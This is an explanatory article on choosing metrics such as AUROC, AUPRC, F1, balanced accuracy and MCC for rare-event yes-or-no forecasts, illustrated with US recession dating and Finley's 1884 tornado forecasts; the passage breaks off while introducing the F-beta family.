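# Choosing metrics for rare-event yes-or-no forecasts: AUROC, AUPRC, balanced accuracy, MCC and F1 under class imbalance

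## What is forecast and the four ways a yes-or-no call can turn out

A yes-or-no forecast, or binary forecast, states whether a defined event will happen, such as the economy being in recession next June, a tornado striking a district this afternoon, or a borrower defaulting. Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call "verification", compares such forecasts with what happened and scores them. The most obvious score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that were right. Accuracy works reasonably well when the event happens about half the time, but it misleads when the event is rare, because a forecaster who always says "no" will be right nearly every time without knowing anything about the event.

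Economists, meteorologists and computer scientists often use one of five other scores. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measure how well a forecaster ranks cases from least to most likely. The F1 score, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) evaluate the yes-or-no calls themselves. The five can rank the same forecasts differently, and some change when the event becomes rarer, even if the forecaster's skill stays the same. All five start from the same four counts, which depend on choices made before scoring: what the event is, which period to look at, and whether a probability such as 12% counts as a "yes". US recessions are a convenient example because their dates are public and economists have tried to forecast them for decades.

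### How US recessions get their dates

Forecasters of the US economy usually take their record of past recessions from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The US government publishes no list of its own. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A committee of macroeconomists decides case by case whether a downturn qualifies. It looks at six monthly series, including payroll employment, industrial production and real personal income without government transfers, and has no fixed formula for weighing them. The committee does not require two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, the rule newspapers use, and the 2001 recession had no such pair of quarters.

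For each recession the committee names a peak, the month when activity was highest, and a trough, the month when it was lowest. By convention, the peak month belongs to the expansion and the trough month is the last month of the recession. The recession with a peak in July 1990 and a trough in March 1991 therefore lasted eight months, from August to March.

The committee announces a turning point only once it has no doubt about it. Since 1980, the delay has ranged from four months (for the peak of February 2020) to 21 months (for the trough of March 1991). The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the 2001 recession was in its last month. A forecaster in the summer of 2008 could not have looked up whether the economy was in recession, because the committee did not announce the December 2007 peak until December 1, 2008.

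NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists four recessions between January 1990 and December 2024, lasting eight months in 1990–91, eight in 2001, eighteen in 2007–09 and two in 2020. Recessions account for 36 of the 420 months, or 8.6%. The share of cases in which the event happens is called the base rate (or prevalence, written π), and those cases are called positives. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025) uses the same 36/420 for the period over which it tests its forecasting models. Because the 36 months fall in four unbroken runs, they amount to far fewer than 36 independent observations.

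The number of recession months depends on whether the peak and trough months are included. In *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis converts the NBER dates into three kinds of monthly series of zeros and ones. USREC leaves out the peak month and gives 36 recession months. USRECM includes both peak and trough months and would give 40, a base rate of 9.5%. Billakanti and Shin name USRECM as their target, although 36 is the count that USREC gives. The difference of four months is a ninth of the 36 events.

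NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists no recession after the one that ran from the peak of February 2020 to the trough of April 2020. Duprey (2026), in *The U.S. Economy Has Grown for 77 Straight Months*, counted the expansion up to September 2026, and the USREC series of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis was still zero for July 2026. The committee announces turning points late, so a zero for a month in 2026 is provisional. The values for months up to December 2024 are more certain, because since 1980 the committee has taken at most a year to announce a peak, and it has never changed a date that it announced.

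How rare recessions are depends as much on the period as on how they are dated. Based on the average lengths of recessions and expansions in the NBER chronology, the economy was shrinking about 14% of the time in 1945–2020 and about 45% of the time in 1854–1919. A forecaster in the earlier period would therefore hardly have faced a rare-event problem.

### The base rate depends on the question

A recession forecast can be scored only if it specifies what it is predicting. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *A tale of two recession-derivative indicators*, separate two targets that economists use, often without noting the difference. A forecaster in month t may ask whether month t+h will be in recession, which we can call the month target, or whether a recession will start at any time within the next h months, which is the window target. Lahiri and Yang borrow a comparison from the economists Stekler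 and Ye, in which a driver setting out on a long trip cares more about whether it will snow at some point in the next eight hours than about whether it will be snowing at one particular hour.

The targets often disagree. With h = 12, the right answer in June 2019 was "yes" for the window target, because a recession began in March 2020, but "no" for the month target, because that recession had ended by June 2020. In January 2008, the first month of a long recession, the right answer was "no" for the window target, because no new recession began in the next 12 months, but "yes" for the month target, because January 2009 was a recession month.

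The NBER dates give these shares for the same 420 months. The month target is counted by the month being forecast, and the window target by the month when the forecaster makes the forecast.

| Question | Positives | Base rate | Accuracy of always saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the month in recession? | 36 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Does a recession start within 3 months? | 12 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Does a recession start within 6 months? | 24 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
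| Does a recession start within 12 months? | 43 | 10.2% | 89.8% |

(The last count is 43 and not 48 because five of the twelve months before the 1990 recession fall in 1989, outside the sample.)

The base rate grows with the length of the window under the window target, by construction, but does not depend on h under the month target. The targets also weight recessions differently. Under the month target, the 2007–09 recession supplies half of the 36 positives and the 2020 recession supplies two. Under the twelve-month window, each supplies twelve. A model that missed the 2020 recession entirely would therefore miss very few of the positives under the month target, but more than a quarter of them under the twelve-month window.

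Lahiri and Yang measured the overlap between the month and window targets on daily data from January 1962 to November 2021, a period with eight recessions. Twelve months ahead, 11.8% of days were positive on the month target and 13.3% on the window target. The two targets agreed on about 95% of days, but on most of those days both answers were "no". Only 83% of the days that were positive on the month target were also positive on the window target, and 74% of the days that were positive on the window target were also positive on the month target. The same predictor generally looked better against the window target. It is disputed whether this reflects a more useful forecast or just an easier question. Lahiri and Yang cite Harding and Pagan's argument that the higher share of positives is an artefact of the definition.

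Forecasters don't have to use NBER months either. Lahiri and Wang, in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, studied forecasts of quarters in which real GDP fell. There were 20 of these between late 1968 and mid-2004, a base rate of 14%. Scores from that study and from a study of recession months are for different events with different base rates, so comparing them is little help in judging which forecaster was better.

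### From a number to a "yes"

Most forecasters begin with a number for each case, called its score, rather than a yes or no. This score is different from the scores that grade the forecaster. In November 2026, for example, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which derives recession odds from Treasury yields, put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%. As worded, this is the chance of a recession at some point before that date. Anyone grading the forecast later should first check whether the model was built for such a window or for a single month.

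The 12.4% forecast becomes a "yes" or a "no" only when somebody picks a threshold, the probability above which the forecaster calls "yes". At a threshold of 50% the call is "no", and at 10% it is "yes", even though the forecaster's belief about the economy hasn't changed.

The number need not be a probability. Lahiri and Yang use the yield spread, which is the interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. A low spread is the warning, so they call "recession" whenever it is at or below a cut-off. The usual cut-off is zero, the point at which the yield curve inverts. The spread works as well as a probability for ranking, but it can't be read as the chance of a recession until someone has fitted a model to it.

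### The confusion matrix

Each case has a call and an outcome, which gives four possibilities. A true positive (TP) is an event the forecaster called, and a false negative (FN) is an event the forecaster missed. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a "yes" with no event. A true negative (TN) is a correct "no". The table of these four counts is called the confusion matrix, though meteorologists and economists more often call it a "contingency table".

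The best-known example is from 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States from March to May of that year, at least one and usually two a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results, which Finley himself had never set out in this form:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
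| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (TP) | 72 (FP) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (FN) | 2,680 (TN) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The same counts appear in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre. Three rates summarise them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

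Recall (also called the hit rate or true positive rate) is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. Finley's was 28/51, or 55%. The false positive rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster said "yes". Finley's was 72/2,752, or 2.6%. Precision is the share of "yes" calls that were right. Finley's was 28/100, or 28%.

Recall is calculated only from the cases with a tornado, and the false positive rate only from the cases without one. Precision is calculated from all the "yes" calls, which include both kinds of case. Finley raised a false alarm on fewer than 3% of the occasions without a tornado, but 72% of his warnings were wrong because those occasions outnumbered the tornadoes by 54 to one. For a fixed number of cases, reconstructing the whole table takes three numbers, such as recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, so any single score leaves out some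 of the information.

The 2.6% and the 72% also have confusingly similar names. Economists often use "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), as Lahiri and Yang do. Meteorologists use "false alarm ratio" for FP/(TP+FP), which is one minus precision. Specialists mix them up. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but this was the ratio, meaning that about one warning in four came true. A rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued warnings on about three quarters of all occasions without a tornado. The group corrected the error in a *Corrigendum* (2009) and found that, of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms between 2001 and 2007, ten used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Printing the formula next to the name helps avoid this confusion.

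### Why accuracy misleads

Finley reported a different number, the percentage of forecasts that were correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} = \frac{28+2{,}680}{2{,}803} = 96.6\%$$

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. As Murphy recounts, Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without studying the weather, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert argued that Finley had wrongly treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, when a forecast of "no tornado" is almost always right.

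If a forecaster who always says "no" switches some calls to "yes", each switch that catches an event adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one. The switches therefore raise accuracy only if TP is greater than FP, i.e. if precision is above one half. Finley had a TP of 28 and an FP of 72. For a rare event that is hard to predict, precision above one half may be unachievable, and a forecaster who wants to maximise accuracy should then always say "no".

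But Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others. Finley described conditions as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, but graded the forecasts as if they had said "tornado" or "no tornado". Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley thought the roughly 800 observing stations were too few for the territory. Within months, Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a measure that gives a score of zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

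### Where to put the threshold

Accuracy treats a missed tornado and a needless warning as equally bad. Few people who act on forecasts would agree, and their disagreement can set the threshold. The principle in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to make whichever call has the lower expected cost. Suppose that correct calls cost nothing, a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss costs $C_{FN}$. Suppose also that the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. For a case with probability p, calling "yes" costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and calling "no" costs $p\,C_{FN}$. "Yes" is the cheaper call when

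$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which maximises accuracy. If a miss is six times as bad, the threshold is 1/7, or about 14.3%. The New York Fed's 12.4% is just below that, so the call would be "no". It would be "yes" for anyone who considers a missed recession more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, so two people can accept the same probability and both be right to make different calls.

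Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley's forecasts avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms. They are therefore better if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is six times as bad, Finley's errors are equivalent to 210 false alarms, compared with 306 for never forecasting a tornado.

Acting on a correct warning usually costs something too. A firm that arranges a credit line in case of recession pays for it whether or not the recession comes. Elkan accounts for this by measuring every outcome from a common baseline, so the costs in the formula become differences: how much more a false alarm costs than a correct "no", and how much more a miss costs than a correct "yes". If the credit line costs 1 and a recession without it costs 7, those differences are 1 and 6, and the threshold is again 1/7. Comparing 7 with 1 directly would give a threshold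 of 1/8, and the firm would buy the credit line a little too often.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because calibrated probabilities already reflect it. The rule fails if the probabilities are miscalibrated or if the forecast is not a probability. For example, a threshold of 1/7 has no meaning for a yield spread, which is measured in percentage points.

When an event is rare, the usual threshold of one half can turn every forecast into a "no". Lahiri and Wang examined the average probabilities that a panel of professional forecasters gave for a fall in GDP. Three and four quarters ahead, these passed the tests of calibration but never rose above 40%, even for quarters in which GDP did fall. A threshold of one half would therefore have made every call at those horizons a "no". A lower threshold would have produced some "yes" calls, but not good ones. Four quarters ahead, the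 average probability was 18% whether or not GDP went on to fall.

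## Scoring a ranking over all thresholds: AUROC and AUPRC

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and forecasters often publish their numbers without knowing who will act on them. AUROC and AUPRC don't require choosing a single threshold because they use every one. At each threshold, the evaluator fills in a confusion matrix and plots a point from it. The points trace a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. The AUROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the AUPRC curve plots precision against recall.

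The name "receiver operating characteristic" (ROC) comes from military radar in the Second World War. Lahiri and Yang (2023) recount in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts* that the curve moved into medical diagnosis in the 1970s and came late to economics, where it is now standard. The precision-recall curve is common in information retrieval, where the "events" are the documents relevant to a search.

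### Building the two curves

In this invented example, a forecaster gives ten months the probabilities below, and the months ranked first and fourth turn out to be in recession. Each row shows the result when the threshold equals that month's probability, so that month and all those above it are "yes" calls.

| Rank | Forecast | Recession? | TP | FP | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
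| 1 | 62% | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 41% | no | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 35% | no | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 30% | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 22% | no | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 15% | no | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 12% | no | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 8% | no | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 5% | no | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2% | no | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

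The ROC curve has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, with a threshold so high that every call is "no". As the threshold falls, each recession month moves the curve up by 1/2, because there are two of them, and each other month moves it right by 1/8. It ends at the top right, where every call is "yes". Recall is 0.5 until the false positive rate reaches 0.25, and 1 from there on, so the area is

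$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.75 = 0.875$$

The precision-recall curve has recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. It has no point for the highest threshold, because precision is 0/0 when there are no "yes" calls. After that it looks like the teeth of a saw: precision drops with each false alarm and jumps back up with each recession month. The usual estimate of the area is average precision (AP), which multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point. In the notation of Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*,

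$$\text{AP} = \sum_m (R_m - R_{m-1})\,P_m$$

where $R_m$ and $P_m$ are recall and precision at the m-th highest distinct value of the forecast. Recall rises only at the first and fourth months, so AP = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. When no two cases have the same forecast, this is simply the precision at each event's rank, averaged over the events: (1/1 + 2/4)/2.

Both curves come from the same ten confusion matrices. Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that, for a fixed set of cases, every point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, as long as recall is above zero. Anyone who has the ROC curve and the number of events and non-events can therefore draw the precision-recall curve without the original data. However, the two areas average the points differently and can rank two forecasters in opposite orders.

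### AUROC as a probability over pairs

We can also get the AUROC of 0.875 by counting pairs. Pairing each of the two recession months with each of the eight other months gives 16 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the recession month has the higher forecast. The recession month ranked first has the higher forecast in all eight of its pairs. The one ranked fourth is below two non-recession months, so it has the higher forecast in six. That makes 14 out of 16, or 1 − 2/16.

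This is true in general. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{event}} > s_{\text{non-event}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{event}} = s_{\text{non-event}})$$

Statisticians already knew this quantity as the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, which they use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the connection to radiologists with an example. A reader rated the brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, which gives 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The reader gave the diseased patient the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the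 same rating in 310. Counting each tie as a half gives 2,642/2,958, or 0.893, which is exactly the area under the ROC curve if straight lines join its points. This holds however the ratings are distributed.

Because every pair contains one event and one non-event, the base rate does not enter the calculation. An AUROC of 0.875 means that if someone saw the forecasts for two months and knew that exactly one was a recession month, picking the month with the higher forecast would be right 87.5% of the time. It does not mean that 87.5% of calls are right. Real forecasting is harder because people deciding whether to prepare for a recession don't know that exactly one of two months is a recession month. The 420 months from 1990 to 2024 form 36 × 384 = 13,824 such pairs, half of which contain a month from the 2007–09 recession.

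### AUPRC as average precision over recall

Lahiri and Yang describe AUPRC as the precision one would expect if recall varied uniformly between zero and one. Suppose a client chooses what share of all recession months the forecaster must catch, with every share equally likely, and the forecaster lowers the threshold just far enough to catch that share. AUPRC is the average share of the resulting "yes" calls that would be right. An AUPRC of 0.75 therefore doesn't guarantee 75% precision at any particular threshold. In the ten-month example, precision is 1.00 if the forecaster must catch only one recession month and 0.50 if the forecaster must catch both.

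Uniform recall also gives every event the same weight. With 36 recession months, each has a weight of 1/36 in the average precision, regardless of how long its recession lasted.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Go to each event in turn, set the threshold t at its score, and note the false positive rate there, FPR(t), and the share of all cases that would be a "yes", which we can call q(t). Then, averaging over the events,

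$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{average of } \text{FPR}(t), \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi) \times \text{average of } \frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}$$

In the example, the false positive rate is 0 at the first recession month and 0.25 at the second, so AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The share of "yes" calls, q(t), is 0.1 at the first and 0.4 at the second, and the base rate is 0.2, so AUPRC is 1 − 0.8 × (0 + 0.625)/2 = 0.75. The theorem is about continuous scores in a whole population, and in a small sample q(t) has to include the event itself for the formula to give the right value. The AUPRC formula differs from the AUROC formula in the factor 0.8, which is the same for every forecaster, and in the division by q(t), which is not. Because q(t) is small near the top of the ranking, false alarms there lower AUPRC more than false alarms further down, while AUROC weights them all equally.

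### What a forecaster without skill would get

Both areas equal 1 when every event ranks above every non-event. A forecaster who gives every month the same probability ties all the pairs and has an AUROC of 0.5. Always saying "no" therefore also gives an AUROC of 0.5, despite its high accuracy. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

An AUROC far below 0.5 usually means that the cases were ranked in reverse. This mistake is easy to make with the yield spread, because a low spread is the warning sign. Reversing the order turns an AUROC of 0.125 into 0.875. AUPRC has no such symmetry. Reversing the order of the ten months changes their average precision from 0.75 to 0.17, not to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

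The no-skill level of AUPRC is approximately the base rate, so it falls as events become rarer, and an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. If a forecaster gives every month the same probability, the average precision exactly equals the base rate. With two events in ten months, any threshold low enough to produce a "yes" call produces one for all ten months, and two of those calls are right, so the average precision is 0.2.

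A random ranking does better than that on average, which surprises many people. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, listed all ten ways of ranking five cases with two events and found a mean average precision of 0.593, although the base rate was 0.40. The reason is that average precision looks at precision only at the ranks where an event stands, and the event itself is one of the correct calls there. An event that happens to land in first place has a precision of 1 by luck. For N cases with R events, Bestgen's procedure simplifies to

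$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{R-1}{N-1} + \frac{N-R}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}}{N}$$

This gives 0.37 for ten months with two recessions. The forecaster's 0.75 is therefore about twice the score expected by chance, although it is nearly four times the base rate of 0.2. For 36 recession months out of 420, the formula gives 0.098, and the base rate is 0.086. Bestgen found a gap of less than 0.01 at every base rate he tried once there were at least 600 cases. So the base rate is a good enough reference for decades of monthly data, but probably not for a quarterly sample covering ten or fifteen years.

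### Calibration and the threshold

Both areas depend only on the order of the cases. If the forecaster halved all ten probabilities, AUROC would still be 0.875 and average precision 0.75, but a firm with a threshold of 1/7 would get four "yes" calls instead of six.

Baygin and colleagues demonstrated this with 5,000 simulated cases and three sets of probabilities. The first set was calibrated by construction. In the second, the same probabilities were moved towards one half, and in the third, towards zero and one. All three sets had an AUROC of 0.825. Their Brier scores differed. This score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.157 for the calibrated set and 0.170 and 0.168 for the other two. Anyone who intends to use the probability values themselves therefore needs another check besides AUROC or AUPRC.

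It is sometimes useful that AUROC doesn't depend on calibration. The yield spread is not a probability, for example, but its AUROC can be compared directly with that of a model that produces probabilities. Lahiri and Yang use the raw spread partly because they then don't have to fit a model, which could be wrong or have coefficients that drift over the decades.

Neither AUROC nor AUPRC helps with choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the forecaster in the example catches one of the two recession months and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 30%, the forecaster catches both, but half of the "yes" calls are wrong. These are very different warning systems with the same AUROC of 0.875. A forecaster whose probabilities never exceed 40% could have an AUROC of 1 and still never call a recession at the customary threshold of 50%. Averaging over all thresholds also implicitly weights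 misses against false alarms, and the weights AUROC uses are rather odd.

### Joining the points on a precision-recall curve

Evaluators can join two points on the ROC curve with a straight line, because a forecaster can reach any point on that line by tossing a weighted coin for each case to choose between the two thresholds. A fair coin gives the midpoint, where recall and the false positive rate are, on average, halfway between their values at the two ends.

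The same coin toss does not produce a straight line on the precision-recall curve. True and false positives both change in proportion, but precision is a ratio with false positives in the denominator only, so it follows a bend. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 events and 2,000 non-events. At one threshold there are 5 true and 5 false positives (precision 0.50), and at the next there are 10 true and 30 false positives (precision 0.25). Each additional true positive therefore brings five false ones:

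| True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

A straight line between two points on the precision-recall curve shows higher precision than any mixture of the two thresholds would achieve. The overstatement is larger when the points are farther apart and when the event is rarer. In Davis and Goadrich's most extreme case, there were 433 events among some 56,600 cases, and the only known point between the two ends of the curve had a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, whereas the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

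Average precision avoids the problem by using steps instead of lines. It weights each gain in recall by the forecaster's precision after that gain, without interpolating between points. In the extreme case, it would give just under 0.03.

When every case has its own score, the choice matters much less, and straight lines may even give the lower figure. For the ten months they give 0.71, compared with an average precision of 0.75. The trouble starts with ties, because a group of tied cases has to enter the "yes" calls all at once, leaving a wide gap between two points. Suppose the forecaster in the example gives only two grades, "high" for the top four months and "low" for the other six:

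| | Ten separate probabilities | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUPRC, steps (average precision) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC, straight lines starting at a precision of 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

AUROC happens not to change, because each recession month now ties with two non-recession months, and four half-wins replace two wins and two losses. The step estimate falls to 0.50, and the correct interpolation gives the same value. This is reasonable, since half of the "high" months were in recession and the forecast doesn't distinguish them from the other half. The straight line starts at a precision of 1, which this forecaster never had at any threshold, so it gives 0.75 and makes the coarser forecast look better than the finer one.

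Baygin and colleagues found the same pattern in 10,000 simulated cases with a base rate of 1%. With continuous scores, average precision was 0.354, and the area under the precision-recall curve with its points joined by straight lines was 0.353. Rounding the scores to seven distinct values lowered average precision to 0.230 and raised the straight-line area to 0.412.

Ties can affect average precision only when they mix events with non-events, and they matter most near the top of the ranking. For example, a recession model that reports whole percentages will give many quiet months the same 1% or 2%, but this doesn't change the average precision if no recession month has the same forecast.

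### Different packages, different AUPRC

Most people get AUPRC from a software package and never choose whether to join the points of the precision-recall curve with lines or steps. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten such packages. They estimate that more than 3,000 published studies had used these packages. Most returned identical AUROC values, but the ten joined the points of the precision-recall curve in several different ways.

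In one test, a classifier picked out a type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells. The ten packages returned six different AUPRC values for the same predictions, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining points with straight lines gave the highest. This is close to a worst case, because the classifier only sorted cells into "yes" and "no". That left two groups of tied cells, so the packages had to fill in nearly the whole curve.

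The other tests used entries to scientific competitions, and the competitors' ranking depended on the package. Thirteen teams had tried to identify pregnancies in which the membranes would rupture early. Chen and colleagues scored them in 14 ways, since some packages offer more than one method. One team came first under three of these, tenth under four and last under seven. The base rate averaged 0.386, so packages can disagree even when the event isn't particularly rare. Another competition, with a base rate of 1.4%, involved working out which genes regulate which in a bacterium. One of its 29 entries came second with one package and 25th with another. In that competition, packages that used steps or the correct interpolation mostly agreed, and those that used straight lines were the outliers.

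The group identified five faults, including straight lines through ties. Some packages always start the curve at a precision of 1, even if the top-ranked cases are not events. Some leave out part of the range of recall or drop some points. One package ranks tied cases in the order they appear in the input file. With the two-grade forecast above, this would give an average precision of 1.00 if the file listed the recession months first, and 0.42 if it listed them after the other "high" months.

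Chen and colleagues tested package versions from August 2023, and some may have changed since. But updates wouldn't remove the whole problem, because two popular libraries, scikit-learn for Python and yardstick for R, each offer both the step method and straight lines. The 0.230 and 0.412 that Baygin and colleagues obtained in 2026 both came from scikit-learn, so naming the package isn't enough to show how a score was calculated. Chen and colleagues recommend stating the package, version and method, avoiding straight lines, and where possible reporting results from two packages that use different methods.

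This matters little for some recession forecasts. Lahiri and Yang used daily yield spreads from 1962 to 2021, which puts the points so close together that the area hardly depends on the method. The risk is greater for quarterly data, probabilities rounded to the nearest ten percent, and warning systems with three or four grades.

### Partial areas

AUROC gives thresholds that nobody would use as much weight as usable ones. The 1990–2024 sample has 384 months without a recession, so a false positive rate of 10% means 38 false alarms. Since there are only 36 recession months, even a forecaster who caught all of them would be wrong in over half of the "yes" calls. Yet false positive rates above 10% make up nine tenths of the ROC curve's width.

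One remedy is to measure the area only up to some highest acceptable false positive rate, β. This partial area runs from 0 to β instead of from 0 to 1, and a forecaster without skill gets β²/2. A standard rescaling, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* (2024) sets out, restores the familiar 0.5 for no skill and 1 for a perfect ranking:

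$$\text{standardised partial area} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{partial area} - \beta^2/2}{\beta - \beta^2/2}\right)$$

With β = 0.25, the partial area for the ten months is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which rescales to 0.71. This is well below the full AUROC of 0.875 because the forecaster's only mistakes are in the part of the curve that remains. The six months ranked correctly at the bottom no longer raise the score.

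The restriction can also apply to recall, for users who would never accept a system that misses many events. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues compared a computer with radiologists on mammograms. They considered a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so they looked only at recall of 0.9 and above. The computer was statistically significantly better in that range (p = 0.03), but the difference in full AUROC was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

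Partial areas lose some of AUROC's simple meaning. Carrington and colleagues object that the usual partial area has no defined relationship to the share of correctly ranked pairs, and that it treats events and non-events asymmetrically. The first objection seems too strong. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (2024) defines the area up to a given false positive rate as the probability that a random event outranks a random non-event and that the non-event is among the highest-scoring ones. In the example, the two highest-scoring non-recession months are in four of the 16 pairs, and the recession month scores higher in two of those, so the probability is 2/16 = 0.125, as before. But few readers will find this joint probability as easy to grasp as AUROC's original meaning.

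A limit on the false positive rate selects among the non-events and keeps all the events, and a limit on recall does the reverse. Carrington and colleagues propose averaging the area below a stretch of the curve and the area to its right. If an evaluator divides the whole curve into stretches, their averages add up to the full AUROC.

Using a partial area also means choosing where the usable range ends, a choice that AUROC was meant to avoid. Two forecasters may switch ranks when that endpoint moves, so the evaluator should fix the range before seeing the results, based on how many false alarms or misses the users of the forecast could tolerate.

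## Scoring calls at one threshold: F1, balanced accuracy and MCC

In the ten-month example, thresholds of 50% and 30% produced two different sets of calls from one ranking, so AUROC and AUPRC can't say which set is better. F1, balanced accuracy and MCC score the calls themselves, and here they give three different answers:

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 1, 0, 1, 8 | 2, 2, 0, 6 |
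| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| MCC | 0.667 | 0.612 |

The lower threshold avoids one miss but adds two false alarms, so it is better for anyone who considers a miss more than twice as bad as a false alarm. F1 is the same for both thresholds, balanced accuracy is higher for the lower one, and MCC is higher for the upper one. Each score implicitly sets how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss.

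### F1 and the F-beta family

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two. If recall is 1 and precision is 0.1, their ordinary mean is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18. Finley's tornado forecasts, with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.55, have an F1 of 56/151, or 0.371.

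Some recession forecasters use F1 because a model that never predicts a recession has no true positives and so scores zero, however high its accuracy. Davig and Smalter Hall (2016) gave this reason in *Recession Forecasting Using Bayesian Classification*, when they compared models at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

F1 is one member of a family. The general form has a parameter β that sets how much recall matters relative to precision:

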